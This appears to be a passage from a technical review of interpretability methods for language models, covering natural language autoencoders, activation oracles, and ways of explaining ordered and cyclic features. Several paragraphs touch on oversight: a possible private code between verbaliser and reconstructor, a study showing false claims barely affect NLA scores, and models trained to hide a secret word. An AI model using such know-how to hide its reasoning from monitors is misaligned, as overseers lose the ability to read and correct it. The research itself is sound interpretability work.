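This is encouraging for experiments on single features, but the agent was looking for something a sentence can state, not a quantity that varies along a curve. An agent also has to think of a variable before it can vary it. If it never considers the number of characters since the last line break, its experiments will be no more informative than the top excerpts.

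### Turning an activation into text and back

NLAs describe an activation in text instead of labelling separate features. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, the verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from, reads the passages and produces an activation.

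Training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises the text that precedes each activation. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This alone gives an R² of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation **h**, and the reconstructor turns each description *z* into a rebuilt activation **ĥ**(*z*). Reinforcement learning then makes descriptions with a higher reward more likely:

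reward = −|**h** − **ĥ**(*z*)|²

Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. The researchers scale all activations to the same length, so the score depends only on their direction. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the writing style it learned in the first stage.

The reward does not require the text to be true or readable, so the two halves could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

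The first stage probably discourages descriptions of shape. Claude's task is to give the features of the text that matter most for predicting what comes next, and the prompt's suggestions include genre, grammar and the direction of an argument. The prompt's closest example to a position on a scale is a list in which two of three promised items have appeared. If descriptions of scales and cycles are rare at the start, the explainer would have to learn through reinforcement learning that they are useful.

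A more fundamental limit is that the verbaliser receives one activation at a time, whereas a circle is a relation between many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of representations.

Researchers could partly work around this by writing seven descriptions that differ only in the day and passing them to the reconstructor. If the seven rebuilt activations formed a circle, the reconstructor must have learned where each day belongs. But the descriptions would still only name the days, so a reader would not see the circle in them.

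NLA descriptions are also less reliable about details, such as names and quotations, than about a text's general theme, and the overall rate of false claims stays about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. This is sensible for a theme but works badly for a character count, which should change from one token to the next.

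### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld use an imagined example to show how a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose a reconstructor recovers only the idea of Texas from both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", so the two phrases would get the same score. Only the first phrase helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, the state capital.

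Descriptions of shape have the same problem. "Monday, one of seven days on a circle" and "Monday, the first of seven days on a straight line" both identify Monday. If the rest of the phrase doesn't change the rebuilt activation, both get the same score. If it does, the score depends on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, and the false straight-line description could score higher.

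Šekrst and Geld accept that steering with edited descriptions, such as changing "rabbit" to "mouse", provides evidence, but they say this evidence comes from the steering rather than the reconstruction score. The same reasoning would apply to a circle. Steering from Monday to Thursday with edited descriptions would show that the reconstructor can locate both days, which it could do whether or not the description mentioned a circle.

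Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how large the gap can be, using a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reconstructor turned two competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose activation was closer in direction to the original activation won. The NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations.

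By contrast, the original description won only 60% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, when another language model changed a single claim in it, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". On average, the false claim moved the rebuilt activation 0.06° further from the real one, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true moved it 1.78° further. The reconstruction was already off by about 22°, so a one-word error made little difference.

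Replacing "circle" with "line" also changes only one word. Unless the reconstructor is unusually sensitive to that change, its score will not distinguish the two descriptions. Denamganaï suggests adding false alternatives to the training and rewarding descriptions that rule them out.

The 60% figure is uncertain, since it comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%. The experiment also assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true. If an original claim was already false, there was no reason to expect it to do better than the alternative. But all the claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone can check. Claims about the shape of a representation are harder to check and probably harder for an NLA to get right.

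### Numbers, dates and differences

Some tests come closer to ordered quantities. In one, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491, but the researchers had rigged a tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this by tracing which SAE features contributed to the answer, including one for "ends in 91".

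A description containing "491" gives the value. The feature also suggests that the model treats 391 and 491 as similar in some respect, as they would be on a circle with a period of 100, so the single-feature label gives more information about order here than the correct number would.

Activation oracles are a related kind of explainer, trained to answer questions about activations, so a researcher could in principle ask one directly whether a quantity is cyclic. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports discouraging results for an oracle that reads Qwen3 32B. When the researchers asked it to predict the model's answers to arithmetic problems, "10" and "12" came up every time, even when the correct answer was −8369. They did not check whether the correct answer was among the oracle's next most likely predictions.

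In another experiment that bears on hidden variables, they collected neutral phrases that Qwen wrote both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict on the activations from both situations in 53 of 54 cases. An explainer that relies so heavily on nearby words would probably also describe the word "called" the same way at 20 characters and at 42.

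A correct answer about a familiar cycle would also be hard to interpret. The oracle for Qwen starts as a copy of Qwen, which has already learned the order of the week. On questions about politically censored topics, an ordinary copy of Qwen given the conversation did about as well as the oracle. An explainer could similarly write "days in a cycle" because it recognised the subject, without using the activation's position.

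Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on dates. They took 996 excerpts from books written between 1700 and 1920, removed any that gave away their date, and used an NLA to describe activations from Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the descriptions and judged which of three periods each excerpt came from. Qwen dated the excerpts more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the original text for nearly all of 32 ways of asking the question. NLAs can therefore reveal information about an ordered quantity that the model does not readily report.

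But the test's scoring does not depend on the order of the periods. Placing a book from 1750 in 1860–1920 lowers the score as much as placing it in 1780–1860, even though the first error is much larger. A model could also pass by recognising three separate styles of writing, without representing time as a line.

Performance on dates improved during the first 100 training steps and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing found the same pattern when they checked whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. They suggest that further training replaces this information with details that help reconstruction more. Longer training on the same objective may therefore not improve descriptions of order. Giving the verbaliser activations from earlier tokens did improve its performance on dates.

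Changing the reward is another option. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a reward that includes a score for proper nouns and numbers, which would discourage vague descriptions. But if the score counts only exact matches, as such scores usually do, a description that gives 1985 instead of 1984 scores no better than one that gives 1785. A reward for ordered quantities should depend on the size of the error.

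The most promising result for geometry concerns differences between activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* studied models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's and gave the difference to an NLA, whose description revealed the secret word for most of the models.

Differences could also help to distinguish a line from a circle. On a straight line with equal steps, the step from Monday to Tuesday is the same as the step from Thursday to Friday, whereas on the idealised circle the two steps point 154° apart. An NLA that accurately described the steps between days could reveal this contrast, but the study compared two models on the same text rather than two values of one concept.

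### A benchmark for order and cycles

No published benchmark appears to test whether explainers can tell ordered and cyclic features from unordered ones. Researchers could build one without much difficulty by creating artificial features whose shape they know. For example, they could assign the names of the seven days to a circle in calendar order, a circle in alphabetical order, a straight line, or seven perpendicular directions with no order. They could then calculate how active each feature would be on real sentences about the days.

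The alphabetical circle tests whether an explainer relies on prior knowledge of the week. The days are in alphabetical order, so the feature that points at Monday also responds to its neighbors, Friday and Saturday. An explainer that still writes "calendar order" is relying on prior knowledge. The researchers should also run the explainer on the same sentences without activity values, to measure how often it names the arrangement from the subject alone.

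Giving the explainer different amounts of data would separate the possible causes of failure:

| What the explainer receives | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| Top excerpts for one feature | Infer neighbours from almost no evidence |
| Excerpts at all levels of activity, for the whole group of features | Find the variable and recognise the shape |
| A table of each feature's average activity at each value | Recognise the shape |
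| Access to the model and a limited number of test sentences | Choose the variable, collect the data and recognise the shape |

If an explainer failed with the excerpts but succeeded with the table, the problem would be the data or the choice of variable. If it also failed with the table, the problem would be its ability to recognize the pattern. The tests should use different amounts of noise, since Ishikawa and colleagues found that a single wrong number caused many failures.

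The benchmark could score an explainer by having it choose among descriptions of equal length and detail that differ only in the arrangement, including one with no order. With four descriptions, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The benchmark should report missed cycles separately from cycles reported where none exist, because an explainer that called everything cyclic would never miss a cycle.

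The test would need real features as well as artificial ones, because real features respond to several things at once. This second part could use features that researchers have already studied with controlled text, such as the position features in Llama and Gemma. Its prompt should not name the relevant variable, the number of characters since the last line break, because the explainer has to discover it.

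## Equations, code and plots as forms of explanation

Most explainers describe a feature in a sentence or two of English, but an equation, a program or a plot can also describe one. These formats differ in what a reader can predict from them, whether a machine can check them, how long they are and who can read them. The weekday circle is simple enough to describe in all of them.

### One circle in five formats

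The label "day of the week" takes 15 characters, and anyone can read it. A reader can use it to predict that the feature responds to "Thursday" but not to "table", and the usual scoring methods test such predictions automatically.

A careful paragraph has room for the shape as well:

> In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the names of the days of the week have a component in one fixed plane, where the seven days form a circle in calendar order, each about a seventh of a turn from the next. The further a point is from the centre, the more strongly the day is present. Points between two days have no known meaning.

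A reader can predict from these 70 or so words that Sunday is about as close to Monday as Tuesday is to Wednesday. To check the paragraph automatically, researchers would first need a language model to turn it into predictions.

The equation gives the activation **x** for day *k*, where *k* runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday:

**x** = **c** + *r*(**u** cos(2π*k*/7) + **v** sin(2π*k*/7))

Here **c** is the circle's centre, *r* is the strength, and **u** and **v** are perpendicular directions of length 1. A reader can calculate the exact change that turns Monday into Thursday, and a program can measure the equation's error on new activations. The equation will be slightly off because it places neighbouring days 51.4° apart, while Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44° to 60°.

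The equation is shorter on the page than the paragraph, but using it requires **c**, **u** and **v**, which have 4,096 entries each in Llama 3.1 8B. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) suggests a way to include these numbers in the length of an explanation. It treats an SAE as a way of sending activations to a receiver, and adds the bits for the feature strengths to the bits for the decoder that reconstructs the activations. By the same rule, specifying one of seven days takes only 2.8 bits per token, but the receiver first needs the 12,288 numbers in **c**, **u** and **v**. The label can omit them because it relies on what readers already know about the week, which wouldn't work for an unfamiliar quantity.

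The paragraph could also have stated the formula in words. "Number the days from 0 for Monday, and place each one that many sevenths of a turn around a circle" gives the same positions as the equation, so the limit comes from using short labels, not from using language. The equation needs words too, because without a definition of *k* it would fit any seven things in a ring. That definition also determines whether the equation describes a continuous ring, where *k* can be 2.5, or seven states, where *k* must be a whole number.

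A short function in the programming language Python gives the same positions within the plane:

```python
from math import cos, sin, pi

DAYS = ["Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday", "Thursday",
        "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday"]

def position(word, strength=1.0):
    if word not in DAYS:
        return (0.0, 0.0)
    angle = 2 * pi * DAYS.index(word) / 7
    return (strength * cos(angle), strength * sin(angle))
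```

Unlike the equation, the function predicts a position for every word, so it is easier to prove wrong. It puts "weekend" at the centre, for example, but in Mistral 7B that word lies between Saturday and Sunday. Anyone can find such errors by running the function on a list of words and comparing the results with measured positions.

A plot of the seven measured points shows the uneven gaps immediately. It can also show something unexpected, such as an eighth word between two days. But readers can only estimate positions from it, and a smooth curve drawn through the points suggests a continuity that the data may not support.

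| Format | What a reader can predict | Can a machine check it? | Length | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Which words activate the feature | Yes, with a language model | 15 characters | Anyone |
| Paragraph | Order, neighbours and rough spacing | Yes, with a language model | About 70 words | Nearly anyone |
| Equation | The position of each day | Yes, by its error | One line and 12,288 numbers | People who know trigonometry and vectors |
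| Function | A position for any word | Yes, by running it | Eight lines and the same numbers | Programmers |
| Plot | Order, uneven spacing and outliers | Only through the data behind it | One picture | Nearly anyone, but it is easy to misread |

### Programs as explanations

None of these five descriptions explains what the model does with the days. A program can describe either a set of positions or a calculation, but it may give the same answers as the model by a different method. A program that steps around a list of months and one that adds month numbers always give the same answers, so answers alone cannot show which one Llama 3.1 8B resembles. Feucht and colleagues had to swap intermediate results to find out. Both programs are always right, so neither predicts the model's mistakes.

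*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models such as GPT-4 could write programs that describe functions whose definitions they could not see. It included more than 2,000 functions, of which 1,000 were on numbers and 1,000 on strings. The model chose inputs, ran each function on them, and described the function in words and, for numbers and strings, also in Python.

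For a numeric function *f*, the interpreter's code *g* succeeded if its normalised error was below 0.1 on inputs from −128 to 128:

average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / average of *f*(*x*)²

For strings, the code's output had to match exactly. Each verbal description was scored by whether a second language model could pick which of three input–output pairs fitted it.

| Interpreter | Numeric functions, code | String functions, code | String functions, words |
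|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1% | 1% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 13% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 23% | 82% |

The gap between 82% and 23% does not mean that words are the better format, because guessing among three pairs is right 33% of the time and a vague description can be enough to pick the right pair. Schwettmann and colleagues also note that this test is more forgiving than exact matching.

The numeric test can also pass code that gets part of a function wrong. One function stays near 9.7, drops steeply at an input of about 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 placed the drop between −6 and 0, both in its description and in its code. At an input of 3, the code returns 0.7 and the function returns 9.7. The code still passes because the two agree over most of the range, which keeps the normalised error to only about 0.04.

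The same leniency can let an explanation pass even if it misses a period. *FIND* includes sine waves and shifts its functions up or down at random. If a wave is centered more than about 2.1 times its amplitude above or below zero, code that returns a constant passes the test. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but a benchmark for cycles would need a stricter score.

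Later agents still run experiments but tend to report their findings in words. *SAGE* (2025) tests and revises several explanations of an SAE feature, then gives a final one in natural language. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes positive, negative and borderline test cases for features of Gemma 2 2B and checks them against real activations. The agent stops once its hypothesis is at least 80% accurate and its confidence reaches 85%. An explanation such as "day of the week" could meet this standard without mentioning the order of the days.

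Other researchers extract programs from a network's internals rather than from its inputs and outputs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does this for transformers trained on single artificial tasks. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to steps a transformer can carry out. The transformers that also handled inputs longer than those in training often implemented simple RASP programs. It is not yet known whether the same is true of language models, which learn many tasks at once. *Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts readable programs, but from a special kind of network, the Discrete Transformer.

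### A small language for labels

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a format between English and code. Ordinary regular expressions are patterns that programs use to search text. Semantic regexes add patterns for meaning, and have three basic parts:

- A symbol matches exact text, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
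- A field matches a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Boggust and colleagues developed a grammar for describing features by examining thousands of them on Neuronpedia. Writers can put the parts of a description in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional, or restrict it to a context such as politics.

One study compared regexes with two standard kinds of English labels for features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, using GPT-4o-mini to write all the descriptions. Accuracy was similar across six scores. The typical regex was 41 characters long, compared with 55 and 139 for the English labels. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature from different examples, it wrote an identical regex 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for the English methods. This consistency makes it easier for a program to find features that do the same thing.

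In a study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of features and wrote phrases that should or should not activate them. They did at least as well with regexes as with English labels on 9 of 12 features. One exception was a weekday feature, for which many people who saw the regex `[:field days of the week:]` wrote only a word such as "Monday", which activated the feature slightly. People who saw the English label, "days of the week indicating specific events", tended to write longer phrases that activated it more.

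The grammar has no part for the order of values on a scale or for a period. A sequence gives only the order of words in a text, and a list of alternatives means the same thing in any order. A regex also either matches or does not, so it cannot express that a feature responds fully to Monday and less strongly to Tuesday. A writer could describe a repeating pattern with `[:field years ending in 3:]`, but only because a field can contain any English phrase. Boggust and colleagues expect the language to grow, and a part that names a quantity, its period and the value with the strongest response would be a natural addition.

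### Scoring rival shapes

An equation can fit well even when another shape would fit better. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues compare shapes directly. Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart any two values should be. For weekdays, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1/7 and so on, three of their rules would give these distances:

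| Shape | Monday to Tuesday | Monday to Thursday | Monday to Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Circle | 0.87 | 1.95 | 0.87 |
| Separate clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method, supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), looks for a linear map *W* from activations to a few dimensions, usually three, that reproduces these distances. It then measures the error, or stress, on activations it did not use for fitting:

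*S* = Σ(|*W***x**ᵢ − *W***x**ⱼ| − *d*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ*d*ᵢⱼ²

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance the shape predicts between examples *i* and *j*. The best shape is the one with the lowest stress. The other candidates were a half circle, a circle with discrete steps, and versions of the line and half circle on a logarithmic scale.

Tiblias and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on short texts that gave a date for each of three people, such as when each one took a bus. For the question of who went first, a circle best fitted the dates at the last token. Clusters fitted best for the question of who was born in a certain season, although the sentences before it had the same form. The circle is surprising, because finding the earliest date within a year calls for a line with 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends. It probably reflects how the models represent dates in general,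 whereas the clusters reflect the question.

Durations and frequencies fitted a logarithmic line, so the step from days to weeks was about as long as the step from months to years. The researchers caution that their test values were also spaced logarithmically, which could have produced this result.

Adding noise to the three dimensions that SMDS had found in Llama 3.2 3B lowered accuracy, while the same noise in a random subspace of similar size had no detectable effect. This is evidence that the model uses information in those three dimensions, but not that it uses the shape of the representations there, because noise would damage any arrangement.

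SMDS can only compare the shapes it is given, and the researchers did not include a helix or a rippled curve. The scores were often close, so they needed hundreds of repeated samples to rank the shapes. The researchers suggest that a model may hold several valid arrangements at once.

A flexible linear map also needs a strict test. Because activations have thousands of dimensions, a map can send the average activations for the seven days of the week to almost any seven points, including a circle with the days in alphabetical order. Testing the map on new sentences about the same days might not expose the mistake. A better test would leave out whole values, such as every date in March, and predict where they fall. When Tiblias and colleagues gave the examples random labels as a control, the score −log *S*, where higher is better, fell from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5. This rules out fits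 to pure noise, but a map could still fit the values in the wrong order.

### What plots hide and what they add

A plot shows two or three dimensions out of thousands. In GPT-2, the weekday circle lies in the second and third principal components, so a plot of the first two would show it edge-on. Plotting averages also hides the spread around them. Bassi and Tomar point out that the averages for each value can lie along a line even when the individual tokens do not. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, present three datasets that have the same principal components: a single cloud, several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

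PCA can also make data without any cycle look wavy. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) demonstrates this with a path that takes each step in a random direction. After *n* steps, the path's position along component *k* at step *t* is approximately proportional to:

cos(π*kt*/*n*)

A simulated random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The first principal component is half a wave and the second is a full wave. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe-shaped parabola. Adding the third component twists the curve into a shape that could be mistaken for part of a helix. A high share of explained variation does not rule out a random walk, because the first three components of a long random walk account for about 83% of its variation.

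Statisticians have known about horseshoe-shaped plots for decades. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, then plotted the members in three dimensions using a method related to multidimensional scaling. The members of each party formed a horseshoe, arranged roughly from political left to right along the curve.

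To explain the horseshoe, Diaconis and colleagues imagined politicians evenly spaced along a line. If all the distances were accurate, the method would recover the straight line. But they replaced each distance *d* with 1 − e^(−*d*), because small distances were more reliable than large ones. This shrinks large distances the most and pulls the ends of the line towards each other. They proved that a horseshoe results when points are ordered along a line and only the distances between near neighbours are accurate.

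Neuroscientists call a similar effect phantom oscillations, a term from a 2023 paper by Maxwell Shinn. Dyer and Kording explain that smooth signals, or signals with small shifts in time, produce wave-like components even if nothing in the data oscillates. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron has the same bell-shaped response *z*(*t*), but each response starts at a slightly different time. For a small delay τ, the response is approximately *z*(*t*) + τ*z*′(*t*). PCA therefore finds a second component shaped like the slope of the bell, which is positive and then negative, like a wave.

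These effects are closely related to Karkada and colleagues' theory of how word statistics produce curves. They assume that the co-occurrence of two years falls off exponentially with the distance between them, the same function that Diaconis and colleagues apply to votes. They predict that plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, which is the path of a point that follows one wave horizontally and another vertically. Word embeddings of years matched this prediction.

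In this theory, the embeddings lie on the curve, and PCA only displays it. The waves don't imply that years form a cycle, or that the model learned the waves to use them in calculations.

### Telling a helix from an artefact

Suppose researchers see a helix in the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 and think it has a period of 10. The table compares what several checks would show for a helix with that period and for a smooth, ordered curve with no real period.

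| Check | Smooth order only | Real period of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the range to 0–199 | The apparent periods roughly double | The period stays at 10 |
| Compare the strengths of the waves | Slower waves are stronger | A fast wave can be stronger than slower ones |
| Shuffle the numbers before fitting | The fit gets worse | The fit gets worse |
| Turn only the suspected circle | No particular reason for the last digit to change | The last digit changes |

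Shuffling is a common control, but it shows only that the order matters, which is true whether the periodicity is real or an artefact of smooth data. Changing the range is more informative. The short periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J are hard to explain as artefacts, because smooth data tends to produce slow waves. The period of 100 is less certain, since it equals the length of the range that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, and the second component of a random walk would have the same period. There is separate evidence for it in Llama 3.1 8B, where some swaps between calendar questions and sums produced answers exactly 100 too high.

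Llama's representation of the character count looks more like a smooth, ordered curve, since Todd and colleagues found no second turn in its three main dimensions on longer lines.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, tested whether there is a real helix in networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Keeping only the first few principal components preserved most of the accuracy. This shows that the components matter, but not that the helix is real, because the first few components of a smooth curve also contain most of its order. Their other check is more convincing because the activations for proton numbers separated odd from even, and a smooth wave would not alternate between neighbouring numbers.

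*Context Is King* (2026) checks whether four methods agree about the rings that prompts imposed on concepts. It uses a score based on distances, the neatness of the ring under PCA, the model's behaviour, and persistent homology, which detects holes in a cloud of points. All four indicated the same structure. Across eight models, the distance score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with neatness and 0.83 with behaviour. Behaviour is the most valuable check because the other three use the same activations. The correlations may partly reflect differences in model size.

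Bhalla and colleagues argue that their curves are more than geometric artefacts because steering along them changes the model's output smoothly. But steering along a horseshoe would also change the output smoothly, so this result does not show that a curve closes into a cycle.

### When a formula fits but explains little

A formula for a real helix can still explain little. The number helix equation predicts where GPT-J represents 37, but it doesn't show what the circles are for or how the model adds. A critic could reasonably call it a compact summary of the data rather than an explanation.

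Kitouni and colleagues showed how experiments can help interpret the parts of a formula. They fitted a helix to their network's activations and changed the helix's parameters one at a time. Lengthening the helix along its axis shifted all the predictions of binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, by a constant amount. This shift resembled the volume term in physicists' existing formula for binding energy. Widening the helix sharpened the downward curves in the predictions, which the researchers think corresponds to the formula's term for an imbalance between protons and neutrons.

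A derivation can also give a formula meaning. Karkada and colleagues calculated the strength of each wave from word statistics, so their formula for years explains where the curve comes from. It also explains how the ripples could help a linear probe read the year. The probe's squared error using the first *r* components falls roughly in proportion to 1/*r*, so each faster wave makes the reading more precise.

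Both examples still need words. Someone has to identify the quantity as a year or a number of protons, and the comparison with physics was possible only because physicists had already named the terms of their formula. Equations, code, plots and words therefore work best together, much as the different accounts of Haiku's character count suited different purposes.

Agreement between formats is weak evidence that an explanation is correct if the same explainer wrote them all. GPT-4's verbal description and code for a *FIND* function with a steep drop agreed because both came from the same misreading of the data. Plotting the code's output beside the real function shows that the code puts the drop in the wrong place.
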